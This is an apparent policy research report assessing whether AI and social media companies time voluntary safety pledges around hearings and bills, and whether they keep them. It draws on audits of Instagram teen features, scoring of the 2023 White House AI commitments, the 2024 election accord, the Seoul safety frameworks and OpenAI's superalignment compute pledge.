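- **Morning.** Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
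- **Around lunchtime.** Trump, cabinet members and House Speaker Mike Johnson ate with the executives. Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Roll Call describes the lunch and the Senate's refusal as happening at the same time but gives no clock time for either.
- **By 4:50 pm.** Johnson and Trump had told reporters about the agreement, but nobody outside had the full text (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).
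- **5:21 pm.** Officials published the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a fact sheet about the order that renamed AI.
- **By 6:38 pm.** The White House had released the signed commitment, since Roll Call quoted it in a report posted at that time.
- **7:20 pm.** Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

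The Senate blocked the bill a few hours before the companies' pledge became public. The evidence that the pledge caused the bill to fail is poor.

Cruz gave several reasons for objecting, none of which depends on the Joint Commitment. He thought the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned Congress against legislating hastily or in a closed manner.

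Cruz's stated reasons may not have been his real ones, but he was negotiating a rival bill with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, which gave him reason enough to block Warner's. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, so the bill could not have passed that day without Cruz's agreement. The wider talks had run into trouble by 11 September, almost two weeks before the date of the White House meeting became public.

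Warner may even have timed his request to the companies' pledge. The request had little chance of success, but a day when AI executives were having lunch with the President was a very good time to draw attention to the lack of a law. There is no direct evidence that he chose the date for that reason. But a researcher who recorded only that a pledge and a failed bill fell on the same day would miss this possibility.

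The pledge may have mattered more in the House. Outside the White House, Johnson promoted the companies' "statement of principles" but didn't commit to writing a law, saying only that lawmakers would keep deliberating. Duball reports that Johnson also called an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and described consensus as "elusive". The Speaker has great influence over which bills reach the floor, so a pledge that Johnson could cite could delay legislation without changing any votes in the Senate. That is speculation too, since Johnson might have done nothing even without the pledge.

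Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, saw the day as the start of a process in which the industry would work out rules it could accept, possibly with some form of certification. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves voluntarily. He wanted Congress to return to the subject in the lame-duck session, after the election but before newly elected members take their seats.

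Belmore (2026) reported two days later, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner had promised to keep pushing the bill. Warner expected Congress to be away until after 3 November, so the companies' pledge could not have stopped any vote in October. If it weakened the case for a law, the effect would have to appear in the lame-duck session or the new Congress.

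### Did the companies want to stop a law?

In September 2026 some of the signatories were asking for a law, which does not fit the simple explanation that companies make pledges to forestall one. By mid-month, prominent industry figures were calling for stronger government oversight, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Several developers had also called for companies to slow the development of frontier models, and Amodei was the most insistent.

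The companies also did not treat the pledge as a substitute for further action. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". LaCasse reports that about two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing their views on what AI regulation should look like. They would have had little reason to do so if the pledge had already succeeded in preventing regulation.

A company risks little, though, by asking for regulation when Congress seems unable to agree on any. It may also want a particular kind. The Senate draft of mid-September would have overridden state AI laws, which would be valuable to companies that face different rules in each state. A company could sincerely want that law, dislike Warner's, and sign a voluntary pledge in the meantime.

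The six companies probably did not all sign for the same reason, and each may have had its own. Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories and would presumably lose more from a slowdown than from an audit. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that safety and innovation did not conflict. Amodei emphasized the "very real risks" and measures still under discussion.

The White House, which hosted the Joint Commitment, had the clearest interest in avoiding a law. Trump opposed legislation and said the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the commitment as an accomplishment in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If anyone used the commitment to forestall legislation, it was more likely the White House than Anthropic or OpenAI.

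This fits the American pattern that Lyon described in environmental policy, where officials turn to voluntary programmes when they lack the votes or the authority for anything stronger. It also distinguishes the 2023 White House pledge, which officials collected while waiting for a law they wanted, from the similar 2026 pledge, which they collected as an alternative to a law. The companies' signatures look much the same in both cases, so explaining the timing requires examining what the officials wanted.

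### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent joint pledge involved King Charles III, who invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. They spent about two months negotiating its ten principles. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

The developers agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of it. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity, prudence and environmental protection. It is unclear whether any of this binds the companies.

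The signing came a few days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to work together on governing AI and warned that the technology was nearing a "tipping point". Burnham's speech cannot have prompted the principles, because negotiations had begun about two months earlier. The speech and the signing could still have been coordinated, or both could have come from the same worries about losing control of AI.

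Forestalling is hard to detect here because the principles are so general. A company that promises prudence has not adopted the easier part of any bill, since no bill simply requires prudence. A pledge like this could still reassure the public, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that even modest programmes can reduce support for stricter rules. But those programmes involved restraints that people could picture, and ten broad principles probably would not have the same effect.

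### OpenAI and the September 2025 hearing

On the morning of the Senate hearing of 16 September 2025, OpenAI announced a restricted version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It would not flirt with users or discuss suicide, even in creative writing. If a teenager seemed to be in serious danger, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, the authorities.

OpenAI chose this date itself, unlike the dates of the joint pledges. Senate committees normally give at least a week's notice of a hearing, so the company had time to take the hearing into account.

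But the post about ages was one of four announcements OpenAI made about vulnerable users within 25 weekdays. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, which published a post about its safeguards the same day. On 2 September it promised parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September.

On 72% of those weekdays, OpenAI had made an announcement that day or in the previous seven days, so an announcement that close to the Senate hearing is almost no evidence of deliberate timing. But this announcement came on the same day as the hearing, which would happen by chance 16% of the time. Deliberate timing is therefore plausible but far from certain.

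Instagram may have needed something new to tell senators in 2021, but OpenAI did not, because none of its executives testified on 16 September. But Matthew Raine, Adam's father, was a witness, so the company could expect damaging coverage that day, and its announcement that morning gave reporters a response to include.

There was also no federal bill close to passing for OpenAI to stop. Other pressures were more immediate. Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. California's legislature had also just passed a bill on companion chatbots. The hearing can explain why OpenAI chose that morning, but the lawsuit better explains why the company was working on the subject at all.

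### Character.AI and the October 2025 bill

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations between under-18s and its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those users to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. It also planned a new system for checking ages.

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement would also require companies to verify users' ages. Character.AI could not have designed a phased withdrawal and a new age check overnight, but it may have known that the bill was coming or brought forward an announcement that was nearly ready.

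Character.AI gave up what the senators wanted to prohibit, which is evidence against the idea that it was trying to forestall legislation. It gave up less than it might seem to have, since the company said that under 10% of its users reported being minors. Some teenagers lie about their age, so the true share was probably higher. Still, a company that only wanted to look responsible could have offered another parental control instead.

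Character.AI's earlier announcements followed lawsuits. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the company announced new safety measures the same week. Two more families sued in December, and within days the company described a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. More families sued in September 2025, six weeks before Character.AI announced the ban.

Unlike a newly introduced bill, lawsuits also make it financially risky for a company to do nothing. A company that keeps offering a product after several families have blamed it for a death risks larger damages, whatever Congress does. To test whether AI companies time their promises to the legislative calendar, a researcher would therefore also need to list court filings and regulators' inquiries, then check whether announcements still come close to hearings in weeks when neither occurred.

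## Whether platforms kept their commitments

In December 2021, the day before its head testified in the Senate, Instagram announced limits on who could tag teenagers and a feature called Take a Break, which would remind them to stop scrolling. When outside testers tried both in 2025, the tagging limits worked, but Take a Break was no longer available. Instagram had announced both in the same post and under the same political pressure, so nobody could have predicted from the timing which would last.

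### How to test a promise

A tester first has to turn a promise into something an outsider can try. In March 2021, Instagram promised to stop adults from starting private chats with teenagers who did not follow them. To check this, a researcher creates an adult account and a teenage account, makes sure the teenager does not follow the adult, and tries every way the adult might message the teenager.

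Safety promises that could be tested are easy to find. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) draws on 352 company press releases and blog posts published between 2019 and 2024. Testing whether companies kept their promises takes much longer, and few people have done it.

Test accounts show whether a feature works under known conditions, but not how often real teenagers run into the problem it is meant to address. Researchers can study that by asking users to donate data on what a platform shows them. Donated data covers only the people who volunteer, and someone still has to classify it.

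Either kind of test needs repeating, because a feature that is missing in one test may appear in a later one. In March 2025, testers could not get Instagram to show a warning it had promised in 2019 for people about to post offensive captions. In July the warning appeared, but slang and a Spanish insult did not trigger it.

A promise can turn out in five ways:

- The company never launches what it promised. In 2019, after press coverage of the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, committed the company to sharing publicly what it learned about the risks. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), it published none of those findings.
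- It launches the measure late, as Facebook did with a tool for clearing browsing history.
- It launches the measure, but the measure is ineffective. Facebook went on recommending political groups after saying that it had stopped.
- It launches the measure and later withdraws it, as seems to have happened with Take a Break.
- It keeps the promise, so the measure arrives on time, works as described and is still there when someone checks.

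A verdict needs a date, because a broken feature can be repaired and a working one can break.

### Facebook's tool for clearing history

On 1 May 2018, three weeks after Mark Zuckerberg first testified in the Senate, Facebook announced a feature called Clear History. In *Getting Feedback on New Tools to Protect People's Privacy*, Egan (2018), the company's chief privacy officer, wrote that users would be able to see which websites and apps sent Facebook information about them, delete that information from their accounts and stop Facebook from linking it to them in future. Egan expected the feature to take "a few months to build".

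Facebook took almost 21 months to release the tool, which it renamed Off-Facebook Activity and made available worldwide on 28 January 2020. Zuckerberg (2020) pointed out in *Starting the Decade by Giving You More Control Over Your Privacy* that this was Data Privacy Day, so the launch date came from an awareness campaign rather than the legislative calendar.

BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Promised A Clear History Tool Almost A Year Ago* cites company insiders who said the feature was "barely an idea" when organisers put it into Zuckerberg's speech at Facebook's annual conference. They called it a reaction to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If they were right, that helps explain the delay, and Egan's estimate can't have been based on much engineering work.

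Outsiders can establish that the tool was late, but not whether it fully works, because users can see the list of websites disappear from the screen but can't see what remains on Facebook's servers. The feature's name also suggested more than Egan had promised. Facebook would remove the details that tied the history to a person, but would still use the information to produce statistics for other companies. Anyone judging whether Facebook kept its promise should therefore go by the text of the promise rather than the name of the feature.

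### Facebook's promise about political groups

Zuckerberg told Congress under oath in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups to its users. The company's own research had suggested that these recommendations steered people towards extremist content. Unlike most promises, this was a claim about what Facebook had already done, so outsiders could test it immediately.

The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) covers what more than 1,900 Facebook users saw in December 2020. They belonged to a national panel that the news organisation paid to share data from their feeds automatically. Reporters judged 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most often to be political, based on each group's name, description, rules and posts. Among panelists who had voted for Donald Trump, political groups made up almost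 a quarter of the top 100 and half of the top ten.

The article appeared on 19 January 2021, and Facebook staff began looking for the cause the same day. The whistleblower Frances Haugen later gave their work logs to Congress. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes two faults the staff found.

Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but its recommendation systems used stored copies, some of which refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours, so Facebook could keep recommending a group for a day or two after listing it. The larger problem was that the filter considered only the last seven days of posts. If a group stopped discussing politics for a week, it came off the list and Facebook could recommend it again. By Facebook's own count, groups moving on and off the list accounted for almost 90% of the times that users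 saw a political recommendation.

These logs suggest that Facebook meant to keep its promise but built the feature badly. They also suggest that it could have found the problem earlier, since its staff found it less than a week after reporters pointed it out. By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated". Two days later Zuckerberg told investors that the company would stop the recommendations permanently.

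The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reports a second test, run from 1 February to 1 June with 2,315 panelists. Just under a third received at least one recommendation for a political group. Facebook replied that even if every group on the list was a mistake, those groups made up 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel, and over three-quarters of them had reached only one person.

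Both figures can be right. The panel saw recommendations for more than 460,000 groups, and 0.2% of that is about 900, enough to reach several hundred people once or twice. Facebook's reply addressed how common the recommendations were, but not Senator Ed Markey's complaint that the company had promised to end them. The reporters probably also missed some political groups, because they searched group names only for the two main parties and a fixed set of politicians.

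The top 100 offers the fairest comparison over time because reporters judged it in much the same way in both rounds. The number of political groups in it fell from 12 to one. The end of the election season may explain some of that fall, but internal data also showed a sharp drop within days of the repair. Facebook's promise was false when Zuckerberg made it under oath, but by the spring the company was mostly keeping it.

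### Testing Instagram's features for teenagers

The most thorough check of a single platform came out in September 2025. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director turned whistleblower, worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, and with three campaign groups, including Fairplay. They tested 47 of the 53 safety announcements on Meta's own list, using accounts set up as teenagers, parents and strangers.

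A feature got a red rating if it was no longer available, or if a user could bypass it by accident or in under three minutes. It got a yellow rating if it worked but had an important limit, such as being off until a user found it and turned it on. It got a green rating only if it worked, prevented harm rather than reducing it, benefited the wider community and was on by default.

| Area | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
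|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on the app | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Fairplay concluded that only one in five of the tools worked effectively and as described. That standard is too harsh for judging whether Instagram kept its commitments, because a tool could do exactly what Instagram had promised and still be rated yellow for being off by default. Of the 47 tools, 17 (36%) were rated green or yellow, meaning they worked at least in part.

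The count has other weaknesses. A single gap in the messaging rules caused two measures to fail, one announced in 2021 and the other in 2024. The testers also acknowledge that they did not try Instagram's tool for resetting recommendations, yet the totals add up only if they rated it red.

The results on sensitive content are harder to dispute. In 2020, Instagram promised to answer searches about suicide and self-injury with links to help instead of results. When the testers misspelled one word, Instagram suggested accounts that promoted self-harm. Meta's AI correctly identified the topic of the search on the same screen, so the company already had technology that could handle the misspelling.

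The promise about adults messaging teenagers shows why the testers were right to test again. In March 2025, an adult account could open a private chat with a teenager who did not follow it by following the teenager and commenting on their Story, a temporary post. Instagram had closed this gap by April, but it left the testers' existing chats open and did not warn the teenage accounts about them. Nobody outside Meta knows when the gap first appeared, so the promise may have gone unmet for anywhere from a few weeks to four years.

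Other features changed without announcement. In May 2021 Instagram let users hide the number of likes and views on their posts. It later replaced the option to hide views with one to hide the number of shares. Take a Break was still on Meta's list in 2025, but the testers found no such setting and received no reminders to use it. Teen Account users do get a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes, which replaces part of what Take a Break did.

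In the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*, Béjar described Instagram's tools as mostly "ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed". Maintaining a safety feature requires staff for as long as the feature exists, long after the publicity has ended. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more people to work on users' wellbeing. Clegg wrote that the work was increasingly urgent because politicians in the US, UK, EU and Australia were raising concerns, according to *Meta, TikTok, other social media CEOs testify before Senate committee* (Ortutay and Hadero, 2024). The released emails do not appear to include a reply, but they show that political pressure was an argument inside the company for doing the work as well as for announcing it.

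Meta said that the 2025 report misrepresented its efforts, as The Independent reported, and called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer. "Speculative" is a fair description of one passage, which suggests that tens or even hundreds of thousands of risky conversations may have passed through the messaging gap, because the testers had not measured how often anyone used it. But the criticism does not apply to their screen recordings of what happened on the test accounts, and Meta did not explain in its general reply what happened to Take a Break.

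The campaign groups wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, so they had a reason to make the results look as bad as possible. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write those sections and does not endorse legislation.

### Four platforms in 2026

A larger audit followed, led in part by Laura Edelson of Northeastern. She also co-wrote the 2025 report, according to Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, so the audit and the report are not independent. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reports that testing ran from December 2025 to June 2026, with support from the campaign group Heat Initiative.

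The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports tests of 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The researchers checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Thirty-five features met both criteria.

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks down the other 51 features. The researchers could not trigger nine of them. Another 34 failed at their purpose or were very easy to get round, and 12 of those were also buried in settings. The last eight worked but were too hard to find. If the only test is whether the company delivered a working feature, half of the 86 features passed (43).

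Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that 73% of Snapchat's features failed, compared with 66% of Instagram's, 55% of YouTube's and 50% of TikTok's. These percentages are a poor ranking of how safe the platforms are, because they don't account for how many features each platform promised. Snapchat had only 11 features to test, while Instagram had 29.

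Meta called this audit "fundamentally flawed", but this time it also answered specific findings.

| Finding about Instagram | Meta's reply | How far the reply goes |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt to reconsider appeared when one teenage account insulted another | The prompt is not meant to appear when the two accounts follow each other | Explains the test if they did, but leaves out bullying between classmates who follow each other |
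| An adult can message a teenager freely once the teenager has written first | A teenager who writes first wants to connect | Answers the charge of a broken promise, since the 2021 promise covered only chats that adults start |
| Teenagers can snooze reminders to take a break | The reminders work as intended, and teenagers cannot dismiss limits set by parents | Holds for families that set limits, which the audit did not test |
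| No warning screens appeared on sensitive posts | The test accounts may have seen no such posts | Plausible, and hard to check without Meta's data |

Meta also said that teenagers with Teen Accounts now see less sensitive content, have less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. If that is true, it matters more than whether each feature passed a test. The statement Duffy quotes includes no figures, and researchers can't measure these changes with test accounts.

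Snap objected that many findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass its protections, which typical users do not make. But an adult looking for children to contact is not a typical user, and the researchers found that an adult account could find and message a child's account without restriction. TikTok said its own review had found its features working as intended, and offered to help the researchers understand the app.

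Platforms kept several promises. Instagram made new teenage accounts private by default, as it had promised in July 2021. Its block on adults starting chats with teenagers now worked. TikTok put children under 13 into a version of the app where they could watch videos but not comment, search or send messages. It also stopped them from signing up again on the same device with a false birthday. Edelson's main lesson was that safe defaults work very well, and that for the youngest users it helps to remove a risky service altogether instead of adding safeguards to it.

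Promises that depended on recognising bad behaviour did much worse. Every feature meant to stop users from mistreating one another failed on all four platforms. Many relied on lists of forbidden words, which users can evade by misspelling a word. This weakness helps explain the poor results without assuming bad faith, but a company that announces such a tool presumably knows about it.

### Features that few people use

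A company can keep its promise in full and still change very little. Snap launched its parental controls, but they covered only 0.67% of its users under 18, according to figures it gave the Senate. If the controls halved some risk for those teenagers, who were otherwise typical, the total risk to users under 18 would fall by about a third of one percent. A default setting that cut the same risk by only 5% for all users under 18 would reduce the total about 15 times as much.

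Cayce Savage, another Meta whistleblower, told senators in September 2025 that the company responds to scrutiny with features it knows are ineffective and "largely unused". That is one former insider's account, but Instagram's design choices do make low use likely. A teenager who wanted notifications only for messages from friends had to work through 50 switches on ten screens. To report a child under 13, a user had to go through seven steps, leave the app and fill in a form on a website.

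Parents who switch on the controls may also see less than they expect. On Instagram, a supervising parent could see which topics a teenager had chosen from a list, but not that Instagram was recommending violent or self-harm content to the same account. The controls also did not reveal a second account on the teenager's phone.

Companies rarely publish the share of all teenagers a safety tool covers, which would settle how much the tool matters. YouTube told reporters that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts felt more confident about their child's safety, but that figure excludes parents who had never used them. TikTok cited its more than 50 preset safety features, which is a count of features, not of the people they protect. Those features are on by default, so low use is less of a concern.

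An optional safety tool that does little can become useful when a platform makes it the default. Instagram introduced Quiet Mode, which mutes notifications, as an option in January 2023. A year later Béjar asked why it was not the default for all children. Teen Accounts, announced in September 2024, included a similar sleep mode that turns on automatically from 10 pm to 7 am. Quiet Mode was one of the few time-management features that worked in the 2025 tests. The change was a real improvement, even though Instagram announced it one day before a committee vote.

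### Whether a law or a hearing makes a difference

In July 2021, five weeks before Britain's Children's code took full effect, Instagram announced that it was making new teenage accounts private, which the code called for. It also promised to keep adults who had behaved suspiciously from finding and following teenagers, which the code did not spell out. The first measure still worked in 2026. In 2025, the testers found no evidence of the restriction on adults, though Instagram may not have classed their adult account as suspicious.

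Difficulty alone could explain why the commitment backed by law was kept and the other lapsed. A default setting is simple to build and leave running, while spotting suspicious adults is difficult and takes continuing work.

Some promises with no obvious link to a law have also lasted. Restrict, a tool from October 2019 that lets a user limit what a bully can do without the bully knowing, still worked as described in 2025. So did the tagging limits from December 2021.

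A legal duty does not guarantee that a measure works, either, though it may keep the measure in place for years. Posos Devrani describes an early survey by the charity Internet Matters on the age checks that British law now requires. Almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their children get round them.

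There isn't enough evidence to say that changes tied to a law last longer. Wood's two studies recorded what companies announced, not whether it still worked later. The 2025 and 2026 tests did check whether features worked, but didn't separate those required by law from the rest. A fair comparison would test one kind of feature, such as a default limit on messages, every few months in countries with and without a legal duty, and record how long it kept working in each.

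The same tests provide some evidence on whether platforms kept promises made just before hearings and votes, because five of the 47 Instagram items date from the week before one of the American events discussed earlier.

| Announced | Feature | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2021 | Limits on tagging teenagers | Worked |
| 7 December 2021 | Take a Break | Apparently withdrawn |
| 25 January 2024 | Stricter default message settings | Failed in March, later repaired |
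| 25 January 2024 | Parents approve changes to settings | Worked |
| 17 September 2024 | Teen Accounts as a whole | Serious flaws in most parts |

Two of the five (40%) worked when first tested, while 36% of all 47 features avoided a red rating. Five items are too few to rule out a difference, and all of them come from one company. But these results don't support the idea that Instagram was more likely to break promises made just before a hearing than those made at other times.

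## Whether AI companies kept their commitments

AI companies' promises are harder to test than Instagram's limits on strangers messaging teenagers, which a researcher can check with two test accounts. Many of the AI promises concern work inside the company, such as how it examines a model before release or which employees can copy it, so most of the evidence comes from what the companies publish or say when asked. Anthropic is a partial exception because it let an outside evaluator see a good deal of internal data in 2026.

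### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments and covers all 16 companies that signed them. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers used documents published up to 31 December 2024 and excluded news reports and leaks. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

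One indicator covered the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. The White House text didn't explain what that meant, so the researchers checked whether a company publicly identified such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Amazon got no point for describing how it trained employees on fairness and privacy. Adobe got no point either, because it described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence of the team's power.

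Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Anthropic and OpenAI failed. Inflection had described its safety staff's role more clearly in public than Anthropic had, but this does not show that its staff had more power.

OpenAI had the highest total, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple had the lowest, with 13%, though it signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract and 52% on Wang and colleagues' page on the conference website.

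| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
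| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Wang and colleagues give both 17% and 23% as the average score for this commitment, and the difference comes from Palantir's score. Their text lists Palantir among the eleven companies with zero, but a table in the longer version of the paper gives it full marks. They seem to have intended 17%, because the text also states that no company got full marks.

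The 92% score for AI-generated content is too high because half of the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received all four points. The average across the 26 indicators for the other commitments is about 47%.

The method's main weakness is that it counts silence as failure. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company with no security. Secrecy may be sensible, since a detailed account of who can access the model weights could help a thief. The scores therefore measure both what companies did and how much of it outsiders can check.

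Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that only one of the eight commitments explicitly promised public reporting. They reply that the commitments still implied disclosure, since the companies made them in public and one of the stated aims was to earn the public's trust. They add that each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible without revealing much.

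That is convincing for the seven indicators on public reporting, where companies had promised to publish something. For the other 23, a zero is better read as a sign that outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise than as a broken promise. A legislator might find a promise that can't be checked almost as unsatisfactory as a broken one.

The scores can also be too generous. Every signatory got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not it did anything there. Adobe got one for a coalition on labelling digital content that it had co-founded in 2019, four years before it signed the pledge. The study didn't try to measure how much of the companies' good behaviour the pledge caused.

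Vague wording made some points easy to earn. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find some flaws but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought even a reward programme with such gaps arguably met the commitment. All three companies got the point for including AI in their programmes.

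Hasty work also gets the same score as careful work on a yes-or-no indicator. OpenAI got all three points for testing its models, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

### Asking companies about the election accord

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, studied the February 2024 accord on deceptive AI in elections, which contained eight commitments and had 27 signatories by the time of the study. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), draws on three occasions when companies could report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and the center's own written request in December for information the companies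 had not disclosed.

About 85% of the companies gave some information in response to Senator Warner's letter. Fewer than half responded through the form on the accord's own website, even though transparency to the public was one of the eight commitments. Twelve companies, also fewer than half, answered the Brennan Center. Six companies reported all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

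The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted companies' claims as true and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. "Not met" included cases where a company gave no information. The center then used each company's best rating from the three occasions. Companies that had filed no report at all accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, so these ratings have the same problem with silence as the White House scores.

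The assessments were sometimes lenient as well. Amazon (2025) replied to the Brennan Center twelve days after the deadline with a general account of its work on AI safety, including watermarks and tests for chemical and biological risks. The reply does not mention elections, but the Brennan Center (2025) relied on it to raise Amazon's rating for assessing election risks from partly met to met.

Other companies made claims that outsiders could check, much as testers tried Instagram's features. ElevenLabs, which makes software that imitates voices, told Warner that it blocked users from copying the voices of active political candidates. Google told the center that it had restricted which election questions its chatbot would answer, and that it required advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election ads. X, by contrast, told Warner only that its safety teams "remain alert to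 any attempt to manipulate the platform".

The center also used its letter to ask some companies about the White House commitments. In its reply about protecting model weights, Google described a general security framework and a new industry coalition, but didn't explain who could access the weights or how it watched for insiders who might steal them. The reply provided hardly more evidence than a search of Google's website had.

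The accord covered only the 2024 elections, so a company that did nothing new before the 2026 midterms would not have broken it. In a June 2026 open letter, Verified Voting (2026) asked technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections too.

### Safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise was easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. The results for the 16 original signatories are below.

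| Result at the deadline | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| No framework | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 16 companies (56%) therefore delivered on time, or ten if a draft counts. xAI's draft applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025. A December 2025 review of the twelve published frameworks still included none from the six companies in the last row. Ten of the twelve came from the original 16 companies, and the other two came from Nvidia and Magic, which joined the Seoul commitments later.

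Most of the leading American developers met the deadline, which is better than their record on many White House commitments. The promise called for a framework by a set date, so anyone could check for one, and a company without one would have been embarrassed at the summit. Several developers already had a framework or were working on one, so it is hard to know how much difference the promise made.

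Besides publishing a framework, the companies had agreed to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that point. The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, found that most frameworks were weak on this. Companies generally didn't quantify the risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them pause.

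Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The companies never promised to meet all of these demanding criteria, so the scores don't measure how much of their promise they kept. But the Seoul text did include the missing limits, so it is fair to criticize the companies for leaving them out.

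### Promises that companies changed

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House signing, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

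OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. When senators asked about the pledge that summer, it replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety efforts across the company, rather than for one team. The original announcement described a problem as well as a team, which gives its reply some support. But that problem was controlling superintelligence, and "safety efforts" could include routine work on current products. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let anyone check either version. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge in its broader form, although the team for which it announced the pledge no longer exists.

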